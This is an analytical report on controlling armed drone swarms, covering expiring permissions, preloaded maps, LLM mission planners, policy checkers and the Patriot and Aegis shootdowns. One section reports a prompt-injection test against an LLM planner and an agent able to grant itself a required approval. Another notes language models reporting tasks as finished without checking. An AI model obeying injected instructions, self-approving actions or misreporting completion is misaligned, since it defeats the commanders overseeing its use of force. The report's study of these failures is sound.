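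An armed drone still has its warhead after it is expelled from the network. If it was following its rules, expulsion may even make it more dangerous, because it stops receiving updates and continues under the old rules. Its permission to attack therefore needs to expire without a further message.

### Tightening and loosening

The ban around the school tightens the rules, so civilians may die if a drone misses the message. If the commander had lifted a ban instead, a drone that missed the message would only pass up attacks that the new rules allowed. Tightening and loosening the rules therefore need different defaults.

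A drone should apply a stricter rule as soon as it has checked the rule's signature, without waiting for the rest of the group. If it holds two versions of the rules and can't tell which is newer, it should obey every prohibition in both. A looser rule can take effect at a set time, so that staff can first confirm who has received it. It should also need approval from the authority that set the original limit, though lower-level commanders could be free to tighten limits themselves. American supplemental measures already work much like this for human forces.

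The message in the last Golden Horde flight added a target, which in effect loosened the rules. It would therefore need the stricter treatment, even though a staff might consider it routine.

Tightening the rules is the safer default for civilians near the target, but making it easy can endanger troops. An enemy who stole a junior officer's key could order the whole swarm to hold fire just as troops on the ground needed its support. General Petraeus had a related worry in Afghanistan, where he barred subordinates from adding restrictions without his approval.

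Many updates both restrict and expand where drones may attack. If the commander moves a 5-kilometre-wide permitted area 1 kilometre east, the update closes a strip on the western side and opens one on the eastern side. If only half the drones receive it, the group as a whole can attack across 6 kilometres, which no version of the rules allowed. The staff could instead send one message that closes the western strip at once, and a second that opens the eastern strip only after every drone has confirmed the first message or lost its old permission. In between, the group may attack only in the 4 kilometres common to both areas.

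### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission lapses at a set time unless someone renews it. It helps most with drones that the commander can't reach. After it expires, the commander can assume that a silent drone no longer has permission to attack, provided its software is working and nobody has hacked it.

Until then the drone is still dangerous. Take a permission with a life of 120 seconds and a drone flying at 40 metres a second. If the commander withdraws the rule just after the drone's last renewal, and jamming blocks the withdrawal, then:

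distance flown under the withdrawn rule = speed × life = 40 × 120 = 4,800 metres

The drone may travel 4.8 kilometres with permission to make an attack that the commander has already forbidden. The renewal should state an exact time of expiry, because if the 120 seconds began only on arrival, a message that took a minute to pass between drones would extend the permission by a minute. All the drones then need accurate clocks, which small devices don't always have. A clock that is 5 seconds slow would let the drone travel another 200 metres before its permission expired.

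A shorter life reduces the exposure but makes the permission more likely to lapse by accident. The table is calculated for a commander's station that sends a renewal every 10 seconds, with 40 percent of renewals lost at random, about the loss rate in Phillips and colleagues' outdoor test with eight drones. With a 60-second life, for example, the permission lapses by accident only if six renewals in a row are lost, and the chance of that is 0.4⁶, or 0.4 percent.

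| Life of permission | Distance under a withdrawn rule | Chance it has lapsed at a given moment | Survives 90 seconds of total jamming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.8 km | 16% | No |
| 60 seconds | 2.4 km | 0.4% | No |
| 120 seconds | 4.8 km | 0.002% | Yes |

Jamming rarely behaves like random loss, so the last column probably matters more than the third. If permissions last 60 seconds, an enemy who can jam the radio for a minute and a half can disarm every drone in range. Commanders who lose enough missions this way will want longer permissions, and the arithmetic sets no upper limit. A sensible length would depend on what lies ahead of the drones, since 4.8 kilometres of open sea may contain nobody, while 800 metres of a city could include several schools.

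Time is also a poor limit for a group that acts fast. According to *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, the number of actions a group can take under a withdrawn rule grows with its rate of action multiplied by how long the permission lasts. With a 120-second permission, a group that attacks every 30 seconds could make four attacks, and a group twice as fast could make eight. Limiting the number of uses removes this dependence on speed. If each drone needs a new permission after every attack, it can make at most one attack under a withdrawn rule. The strongest arrangement would combine both limits, so that each permission covers one attack, which must be made within a set time.

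Someone also has to decide whether renewals should be automatic. If a computer sends them every 10 seconds until a person presses stop, the expiry protects against a broken radio link but not against a commander who is asleep, dead or looking at another screen. If a person had to renew every permission each minute, they would soon do it by reflex. A compromise might be to renew automatically for half an hour at most, after which a person has to decide again.

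### Maps loaded before launch

Expiring permissions work well only where the radio works most of the time. Carey's plan, which the Lieber Institute published in August 2026, is to load a map of the settings for each area and time before launch, so it doesn't depend on a radio link.

Staff would divide the operating area into cells and give each one a risk class, a limit on autonomy and a period during which these settings apply. Each type of drone would have a certified rating for what it can do reliably. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated drone could attack a defined class of target on its own during the set period. In a cell with a hospital, only drones with a higher rating could attack on their own. The others would need direct human control, so they couldn't attack there without a radio link.

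A drone on a single flight might cross a village, a friendly platoon's position and empty enemy ground. Its settings would change when it crossed a line on the map or at a set time, without needing a message that an enemy could jam. When a period ended, the drone would switch to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new map. Carey presents this as an extension of instruments that armed forces already use, such as kill boxes. Each cell of the map would have a named author and a time stamp.

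The drone has to know where it is, though. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows. If it grew by 30 metres a minute, it would reach 600 metres after 20 minutes. A ban on attacks within 500 metres of a hospital would then have to cover 1,100 metres to give the same protection. Carey replies that engineers can measure drift and that a drone should not be certified for a cell that needs more accuracy than it has. That is a good answer if the drone also tracks its error in flight and obeys the strictest rule of any cell it might be in. In a town with small cells, the error might soon span every cell, and the drone would have to follow the strictest rule in the town wherever it was.

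Maps that go out of date are a harder problem. People on foot can cover about 2.5 kilometres in half an hour, so a cell that was empty at launch may contain a column of refugees by the time a drone arrives. This suggests a rough limit on how long a cell can stay open:

longest safe period = distance to the nearest civilians ÷ their speed

If the nearest village is 5 kilometres away and everyone walks at 5 kilometres an hour, the time limit is an hour. If the villagers can drive at 60 kilometres an hour on a clear road, it falls to five minutes. The limit has to be counted from when someone last observed the village, not from when the drone takes off.

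Carey accepts that keeping the map right as the battle moves "is the real work". He expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells in real time and would welcome machine-drafted maps, as long as people make the final designations. But a better map at headquarters doesn't help a drone that has already lost contact. That drone's map must expire quickly and fall back to a strict default, which brings back the problem of aborted missions. The map's real advantage is that the default can differ from place to place, so a drone that loses contact could still be allowed to attack in an empty area but not in a town.

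### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) also proposes that people decide before launch, but in a much fuller document called an advance control directive. The name comes from the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. The commander works through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They can slow the simulation down to follow decisions that a machine would make too fast for anyone to follow in real time, or speed it up during a long patrol in which almost nothing happens.

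The commander then signs a directive that lists the missions it covers, the goals, the acceptable risks, the legal obligations and who is responsible for which functions. It also specifies what records the machine must keep and how to recover it if it is damaged. In flight, the machine compares what it senses with the situations in the directive and carries out the response the commander authorised.

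A directive can respond to events that no map shows, such as an unexpected loss of fuel. But the machine must recognise the situation it is in to follow a directive, while it needs only its position and the time to use Carey's map. An enemy who can imitate a warship's signals could trigger the wrong part of a directive, but would have to deceive the navigation system to trigger the wrong cell of a map. The two would work well together if the map set the outer limits and the directive chose only among the actions those limits allow.

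Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life are complicated and patients' conditions change quickly. She suggests that machines may be easier to plan for, since people can restrict them to a few functions and a machine can't change its mind or depart from what the commander authorised. This argument is only half convincing. Care directives often fail because circumstances have changed since the patient signed, and a machine that can't depart from an outdated plan would make that problem worse.

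The comparison is more useful for deciding when a directive should lapse. A patient's directive is invalid if the patient signed it on the basis of misleading or insufficient information, and Devitt applies the same reasoning to commanders. A commander's directive could therefore list the facts it relies on, such as "no civilians in the harbour", and lapse as soon as the machine detects that one of them is false. The remaining danger would be that one of them is false and the machine's sensors can't detect it.

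### Waiting for the swarm to settle

Sending every rule change immediately may be a mistake, even when the radio works and the commander can reach the swarm at any moment. A swarm needs time to settle after an instruction, and a new one that arrives too early can leave it performing worse than a later one would. Researchers call this benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence".

*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a square field to find coloured targets. Each robot misread the direction it received by a random amount, then corrected itself by averaging its direction with its neighbours'. Every new command brought the errors back, so the averaging had to start again. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it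 together, so the group had to stay reasonably close.

In one condition, commands took effect immediately. In another, a 10-second delay in each direction meant people waited 20 seconds to see the result of a command. A third had the same delay, but the screen showed the robots' predicted positions.

| Condition | Commands sent | Connectedness of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
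| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

With the delay, people sent fewer commands and the swarm held together better, but people also found fewer targets. The experiment shows that frequent commands make a swarm less cohesive, which may or may not matter for the task, but not that leaving a swarm alone always improves its work. The prediction recovered most of the lost performance while people still sent relatively few commands.

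Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that the effect exists for a class of mathematically simple swarms and gave a method for calculating the best moment to send a command. A swarm on its way to one formation may pass through a position from which the next formation is quicker to reach, so redirecting it immediately can take longer overall. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to judge the best moment approximately, especially with a display that shows how far the robots have come towards agreement. Without such a display, an operator could estimate that progress from the time since the last command and from how closely the robots keep together and follow their ordered direction, according to the survey *Towards Bi-Directional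 Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018).

Too much influence can also do harm when the operator lacks information. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated a swarm that chooses a site much as honeybees choose a nest. The best site lay behind traps that the operator didn't know about. When the operator's signals influenced the robots weakly, the traps destroyed at most 21 percent of them. When the influence was stronger, the traps destroyed at least 80 percent. The weaker signals left the swarm free to settle on a different site.

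Partly ignoring its operator can help a swarm in a search task, but it would be unacceptable for a swarm to even partly ignore a ban on attacking a school. The results on timing and influence therefore apply to goals, routes and priorities, not to prohibitions. A prohibition should go straight to each drone's rule-checking layer and block attacks at once, even if the swarm is halfway through a manoeuvre.

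A new ban can still disrupt the swarm, because several drones may lose their targets in the same second and start competing for those that remain. A brief pause in all attacks would give them time to divide up the remaining targets, with every reassignment going through the checks again. If troops under fire depend on the drones, the commander may have to exempt their defence from the pause, but not from the new ban. Looser limits and new priorities can usually wait until the swarm has settled. Staff should also combine small changes where they can, since a swarm that receives a new one every minute may never settle.

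## How does one commander instruct and supervise many machines?

Participants in Walker and colleagues' experiment gave their simulated robots one simple kind of order, a direction to move in. A commander in a real operation has to specify much more, and has less time for each machine as the group grows. The usual solution is to give less detailed orders and let software fill in the rest. The software then makes decisions that a person used to make, including some that determine whether the group follows its rules.

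### From piloting to stating an intent

Piloting is the most detailed form of control. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer, writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that nearly all military drones still need a person to navigate, fly, work the camera and guide the final approach to a target. If the rules forbid flying over a school, the pilot steers around it. But each drone needs its own pilot and becomes useless if an enemy jams its radio link.

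A commander can instead give each robot its own task. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) gives the example of a soldier who leaves a few small robots behind to guard a building. The soldier might assign each one a patrol route and then adjust their timing. The soldier no longer steers the robots but can still check every route against the rules.

The work grows with the number of robots, though. Researchers estimate how many robots one person can handle with a measure called fan-out:

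fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long a person needs to instruct it. If a robot can work alone for 290 seconds and needs 10 seconds of instruction, one person can handle (290 + 10) ÷ 10 = 30 robots. Robots that work closely together need more attention. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two robots pushing a box, where the operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight.

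The commander can avoid most of this effort by calling a play, which is a prepared group behaviour like those in Golden Horde. The commander picks a play, sets a few details such as the place, and starts it with one command, whether the group has five robots or fifty. The commander no longer chooses which robot does what, so a ban on flying over the school works only if someone wrote it into the play, entered it as a detail, or stored it in each robot's rule-checking layer. Young and Kott also describe a mixed method, in which the commander reviews the tasks in a play and keeps control of some of them. For an armed group, the obvious task to keep is the decision to attack.

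The least detailed order states only an intent. Corbett suggests taking the "key tasks" from a commander's intent and loading them into drones before launch, so that a drone still has tasks to carry out when jamming cuts it off. In his example, isolated drones visit a list of areas in order and compare their camera images with a list of enemy systems. When a drone finds a match, it works out the location and flies back towards its operator until it can report. Artillery may then fire at that location, but the drone itself does not attack.

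The commander no longer chooses the method and may learn only afterwards what the drone did. Corbett picked key tasks because they are the easiest part of an intent to translate for a machine, while the operation's purpose is harder. A drone that has only a list of areas to search will keep searching even when a soldier who knew the purpose could see that the search had become pointless.

### OFFSET: one person and 174 robots

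The largest public test of plays was OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It divided a mission into layers. The operator turned the mission's aims into tactics for the swarm, such as surrounding a building. Each tactic consisted of "primitives", actions by single robots such as flying to a point and turning the camera. Algorithms then worked out the movements. The operator dealt only with the top layers and could build new tactics without programming any robot.

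Two teams built complete systems and tried them in mock battles at urban training sites. Northrop Grumman's team, which included Taranta, had more than 250 small air and ground vehicles. In the final exercise, in November 2021, one person used gestures on a screen or in virtual reality to control 174 of them, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. An earlier project under the same programme manager had needed two people to control 50 aircraft.

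The other team's system was called CCAST. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), a single "swarm commander" used a virtual-reality display to assign tactics to individual vehicles or teams. When a vehicle's battery ran low, another took its place automatically. The vehicles communicated through fixed access points, and neighbouring vehicles could exchange messages only if both had a connection. In built-up areas, vehicles sometimes had no connection, which increased the risk of collisions.

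*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the CCAST commander's workload during the final exercise. An algorithm estimated five components of workload, combined them into an overall figure and compared it with a threshold for overload. The commander often exceeded the threshold but still completed the missions. Adams said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that each overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time", and that temperature and wind often made the missions harder. IEEE Spectrum reported that the commander was overloaded 3 percent of the time in one particularly hard multi-day experiment, or the equivalent of about five minutes in a three-hour shift.

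This is good evidence that one trained person can keep a hundred robots working. It is weaker evidence that one person can control their use of force, because success in the study meant completing the mission, and a commander can do that without noticing a mistaken attack. Five minutes of overload may do no harm while the robots are flying home, but the commander is likely to be busiest when the swarm finds targets.

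### The Pentagon's prize challenge

Operators still have to learn menus and gestures to call plays, but the Pentagon wants them to be able to give orders in ordinary language. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for buying commercial technology, announced a contest with up to $100 million in awards (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). The Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group are partners. Entrants have to build an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for many kinds of vehicle. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group, wanted commanders to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. If the orchestrator works, a commander could state limits on force in the same sentence as the task.

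The contest runs in rounds, and a company that fails one is eliminated. The first round covers only software and later ones use real vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026). The last stages include "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". The newspaper described a six-month competition, but the contest was still under way in November. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reported that evaluators had put entries through live testing and were considering whether each reduced the operator's workload. The department will publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

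The large AI companies took part on very different terms:

- OpenAI did not submit a bid, but two of its partners included its open-source model in theirs, and the Pentagon selected both. People familiar with the plans told the Los Angeles Times that the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, work with the weapons or have authority over targets.
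- SpaceX and xAI submitted a successful proposal together, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*.
- Anthropic submitted a bid while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its technology, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported. The Pentagon did not select it. The company has argued that AI is not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons.
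- Google's bid succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

Some defence officials also wanted to restrict language models to translation. How much this restricts them depends on the order. One of the Pentagon's examples, "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", leaves little to interpret beyond the fact that a USV is an uncrewed boat. Another, which Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* attributes to the Defense Innovation Unit, is to shadow "that vessel" at twenty kilometres and avoid radar exposure. Translating this order involves some planning, because the software has to determine which vessel the commander means, what counts as exposure, and what to do if the boat can't both keep its distance and stay hidden.

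### Letting the model plan

In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues let language models run whole drone missions. A person describes the goal in a sentence or two. The model then reads the drones' positions, calls a function such as "take off" or "go to", checks the result and chooses the next step, without human help. Six models each directed ten simulated drones, with ten runs per mission. The missions were civilian: covering an area with cameras, forming a star, and collecting sensor readings to decide whether to water a field. The table shows how often four of the models completed a mission with no collisions and every drone landed safely.

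| Model | Cover an area, with a planning tool | Form a star | Decide on watering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT 5.2 | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 20% | 30% |

GPT 5.2 often sent the drones to the right places in the first mission but failed to land them and switch off their motors. Each run of the star and area missions began from identical conditions, so the differences between runs came from the model alone. A commander who gave the same order twice could get different results. Missions also took minutes, with GLM needing about 250 seconds to cover the area when a planning tool calculated the positions and about 351 seconds without the tool.

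The watering mission is the most relevant to rules of engagement. The rule was to water the field if average humidity was below 57 percent or average temperature was above 30 degrees. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek collected all the readings in 90 percent of runs, but made the correct decision in only 40 percent. GPT tended to water when it shouldn't, and DeepSeek tended not to water when it should. A rule of engagement such as "inside Area Blue and before 18:00" is the same kind of rule, and one line of ordinary code can apply it correctly every time.

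These models are about a year old, and current ones would probably do better. But even with a much better model, rules that ordinary code can enforce would be better enforced in code.

### Letting the model fill in a form

Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, gave the model a much smaller job. Speech-recognition software writes down what the operator said, and a small language model turns the text into a form with four fields:

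- the action, from a list of 13, such as "inspect" or "land"
- the drone or team that should do it, from a list of nine
- any details, such as a location
- the model's confidence, from 0 to 1

Fixed software then rejects any action that the drone can't perform at that moment. It carries out the command if confidence is high, prompts the operator to confirm it if confidence is medium, and prompts the operator to repeat it if confidence is low. Critical commands such as "abort" always need confirmation.

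The model also corrects words that sound alike, changing "drone too" to "drone two", for example, and lowers its confidence each time it does. The team tested this with 10,000 rounds of synthetic speech in 14 voices and 11 accents.

| | Action and drone both correct | Critical commands carried out in error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sound, no correction | 51% | 32% |
| Clean sound, with correction | 70% | 7% |
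| Noisy sound, no correction | 42% | 41% |
| Noisy sound, with correction | 63% | 15% |

The corrections helped a lot, but an error rate of 15 percent would be alarming with weapons. The test was deliberately hard. It left out the drone's name in 15 percent of commands and sometimes turned a harmless command into a critical one. Some of the synthetic speech was difficult even for people to understand. No drones flew, and no operator took part, so the results don't show how many errors a person would have caught when asked to confirm. Ameri and colleagues chose a small model that runs locally because cloud models respond too slowly, but they report no response times for their own system.

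Some of the mistakes would matter more if the drones were armed. The model had difficulty distinguishing "abort", which ends the mission and brings the drone home or lands it, from "suspend", which makes it hover. An operator who shouts "stop what you are doing" could mean either. With armed drones, the operator could also mean "stop attacking", and a hovering drone may still be able to fire.

The two papers tested different tasks, so we can't tell from their scores which design is better. The form's main advantage is that people can inspect what it allows. Its 13 actions and nine possible recipients make 117 combinations, not counting any details, and a tester could go through them in an afternoon. Iannoli and colleagues also restrict the model to a fixed set of functions, but the model chooses their order and determines when the mission ends, so there are far too many possible sequences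 to check.

However, a form can pass on only what it has fields for. If a commander says "search the valley but keep away from the school" and the form has no field for places to avoid, the software may send the drones to search the whole valley. The software should therefore show the commander the completed form, preferably on a map, and reject any order containing words it couldn't match to a field. Spoken orders should never loosen the rules of engagement, since a misheard word could remove a prohibition.

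### Checking the model's plan against written policy

A plan can also break a rule even when each step looks harmless. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that arranges medical evacuations. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo list, and sends the aircraft. Each step is permissible on its own, but the notes on the cargo list now mention ammunition, and carrying ammunition under a medical marking misuses the protection.

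Their software, published in October 2026, splits each written policy clause into as many as three parts: where something may happen, when or in what order, and what the text involved says. It judges each part "satisfied", "presumably satisfied", "presumably violated" or "violated", and the worst verdict counts. Before the agent acts, the software tries the action on a copy of its model of the world and permits it only if the verdict allows. When it blocks an action, it names the clause and the evidence. Arkin's governor also named the rule behind a refusal, but it tested each attack separately, whereas this software takes earlier steps into account.

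The team wrote nine sequences that broke the rules and nine that didn't. A simpler check of each action alone missed six of the nine violations and blocked three of the nine legitimate sequences. The full check, set to block doubtful cases, stopped all nine violations and blocked none of the legitimate sequences. It also made no mistakes in 400 randomly varied medical evacuation scenarios and 400 randomly varied military supply scenarios. Each check took about five microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model needs to respond.

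In a further test, a small language model planned the steps itself, and the researchers slipped a malicious instruction into its input. The model reached a forbidden result in 6 of 12 runs without the check and in none with it. In 400 runs with a simple planner that didn't know the rules, the check cut the share of runs with violations from 77 percent to zero, but it also cut successful deliveries from 100 percent to 85 percent. The deliveries that failed had no lawful destination within reach.

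The researchers ran all of this in simulation, without weapons, and wrote the violations themselves. The part that reads text looks for words on a fixed list, so anyone could get past it by describing the ammunition in other words.

The team also found that some of the agent's functions could produce a forbidden result without passing through the team's check, and that the agent could grant itself the permission a rule required. The team closed both gaps, but a swarm could easily have similar ones. A rule that no drone may attack without a commander's approval fails if the planning software can fill in the "approved" field.

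### Does human approval keep control?

Military officials often answer worries about such software by saying that a person stays in charge. In the Pentagon's November announcement, carried by Newsroom America, Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps manage its unmanned systems, said that the orchestrator "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". For attacks, this usually means that someone has to approve each one, and the value of that approval depends heavily on how much time the person has:

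time per decision = time between one drone's proposals ÷ number of drones

If each drone proposes one attack every ten minutes, an operator who does nothing else has an average of two minutes for each decision with five drones, 20 seconds with 30, and about 3.4 seconds with 174, the number of vehicles one person controlled in OFFSET. Proposals will probably arrive in bursts, when the swarm reaches an area with many targets. In 20 seconds a person can look at a picture and a map, but can't watch a building long enough to see whether a family lives there.

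People also tend to trust a machine's recommendation more than they should, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s, people with a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed problems it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

Suppose a swarm's software proposes 100 attacks and five are mistakes. A careful operator who catches four of the mistakes lets one through, while a hurried operator who catches only one lets four through. In both cases, the log would show that a human approved every attack that went ahead. Better software would make fewer mistakes, but an operator who has seen 500 correct proposals in a row is unlikely to study the next one closely.

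Defenders of large swarms reply that nobody should try to approve everything. Under supervision by exception, software handles routine matters and refers only unusual ones to a person. The OFFSET exercises support this approach for tasks such as replacing a drone with a low battery. Kekatos and colleagues' check can work this way too, sending doubtful cases to the operator along with the clause at stake. An operator who gets three such cases an hour has time to think about each one.

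This depends on the software identifying which cases are doubtful. Nothing would have prompted the swarm that attacked the hospital ship in the Naval Postgraduate School's scenario to request help. The language models in the drone simulations sometimes treated a task as finished without checking, so an operator waiting for reports of problems would have received none.

Ameri and colleagues warn that constant requests for confirmation would make a system unusable. They cite a study of remote pilots in which sound alerts improved decisions when the workload was light but worsened the pilots' sense of position when it was heavy. Extra alerts might therefore do the most harm under a heavy workload, when the operator most needs help.

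Supervision by exception seems well suited to movement, searching and maintenance, where a person can usually correct a mistake. It is much less convincing for attacks, where the number of requests should depend on how many the operator can examine properly rather than on how many drones are in the air. If an operator needs two minutes per decision, the group could send one request every two minutes and hold the others back. If the operator did not answer, the drones would not attack. Some targets would escape, and requests to defend troops under fire would have to go to the front of the queue.

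Commanders could also test whether operators are still paying attention. Airports do this by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images that security staff examine. A swarm's software could add a few false proposals that it would never carry out, such as an attack on a marked clinic. If an operator approves one, that operator's group of machines should lose its permission to attack until someone else takes over.

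## What has combat shown about weapons that act within preset rules?

Air defence crews have supervised weapons that can fire on their own since the 1980s, so they have the longest record of setting rules of engagement for machines. Official inquiries have examined some of their worst mistakes in detail. There is much less evidence on drone groups in combat, and most of it comes from journalists, manufacturers and people who have examined wreckage.

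### Aegis and its doctrines

Aegis is the US Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles. Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that Aegis and the Army's Patriot both have an automatic mode for raids too large for people to handle. He adds that crews can quickly return either system to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

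Crews set the automatic reactions through "doctrine", which here means instructions stored in the ship's computers. According to a US Navy specification for ship manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, sailors enter doctrine by hand to select and adjust the ship's automated reactions to threats and surroundings. The ship can match weapons to threats manually, semi-automatically or automatically. The manuals must explain what the system can and can't do in each mode, to help officers develop their own ship's doctrine. The specification covers Navy combat systems in general, and the doctrine that a particular Aegis ship uses in combat is secret.

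In a hypothetical example, a captain in the open ocean could activate a doctrine that lets the ship fire automatically at any fast, low object coming straight at it. Near a busy airport, the captain could switch to a doctrine under which the computer tracks the object and recommends a weapon, but only an officer can fire it. The crew can make this change without a radio link because they are aboard the ship, while the commander of a distant swarm needs one.

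Human supervision has not prevented deadly mistakes. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's commanders were dealing with aircraft and gunboats at once near a commercial airway, and Work blames this overload and thinks better automation might have helped them. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* puts more weight on the possibility that crews involved in wrongful Aegis and Patriot engagements did not understand what their automation could do. Both explanations could be right, but more automation won't help a crew that misunderstands it.

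On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet returning to its carrier in the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, were attacking the carrier's group at the time. Both crew members of the downed jet survived. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, Navy investigators blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, which apparently means nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough. Their summary does not give the mode the ship was in, so the case is not evidence for or against automatic fire.

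### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot defends troops and bases on land. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when the operator authorises a shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, thought the mode unsuitable for airspace full of aircraft, where a computer is more likely to misidentify something. The mode also gave operators few chances to influence a decision. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley warned against that reliance in a 1992 paper, with little effect.

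On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, found that the battery had obeyed its rules of engagement. These allowed it to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. Its computer identified such missiles partly by their flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover many models from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met those criteria.

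The Patriot crew could check the aircraft's identity using identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a friendly aircraft's equipment automatically replies to a coded radio signal. They got no reply because the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that its own crew didn't know about. The battery could send only the encrypted version of the signal because it had not loaded the codes for a simpler version that all coalition aircraft used. But if the Tornado's equipment had lost all power, it probably wouldn't have answered the simpler signal either.

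The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no access to the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course, but they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

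The rule, the perception and the link all failed here. The rule was probably the easiest to fix, since someone could have narrowed the criteria to Iraq's missiles before the war.

After this shootdown, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. According to Hawley, this safeguard contributed to the next shootdown. Radar interference made the system detect a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan White. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings, as Ricks reported in *Investigation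 Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

The false missile was a failure of perception, but the order shows a different danger. Commanders had changed one setting and left another in place, and the officer didn't know or had forgotten that the combination would cause immediate firing. A swarm with stored rules and a separate permission to attack could have the same fault. Its software should show the commander what a change will trigger before it takes effect.

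The Air Force, which controls when Patriot units may fire, then barred them from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so limits that had been too loose were now almost unworkable. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, and luckily no more Iraqi missiles came.

### Why good automation still hit friendly aircraft

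The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and that none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But the two shootdowns made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

The numbers of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles help to explain this. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days the panel studied, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Suppose that a system mistakes only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile:

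false alarms = 41,000 ÷ 4,000 = about 10

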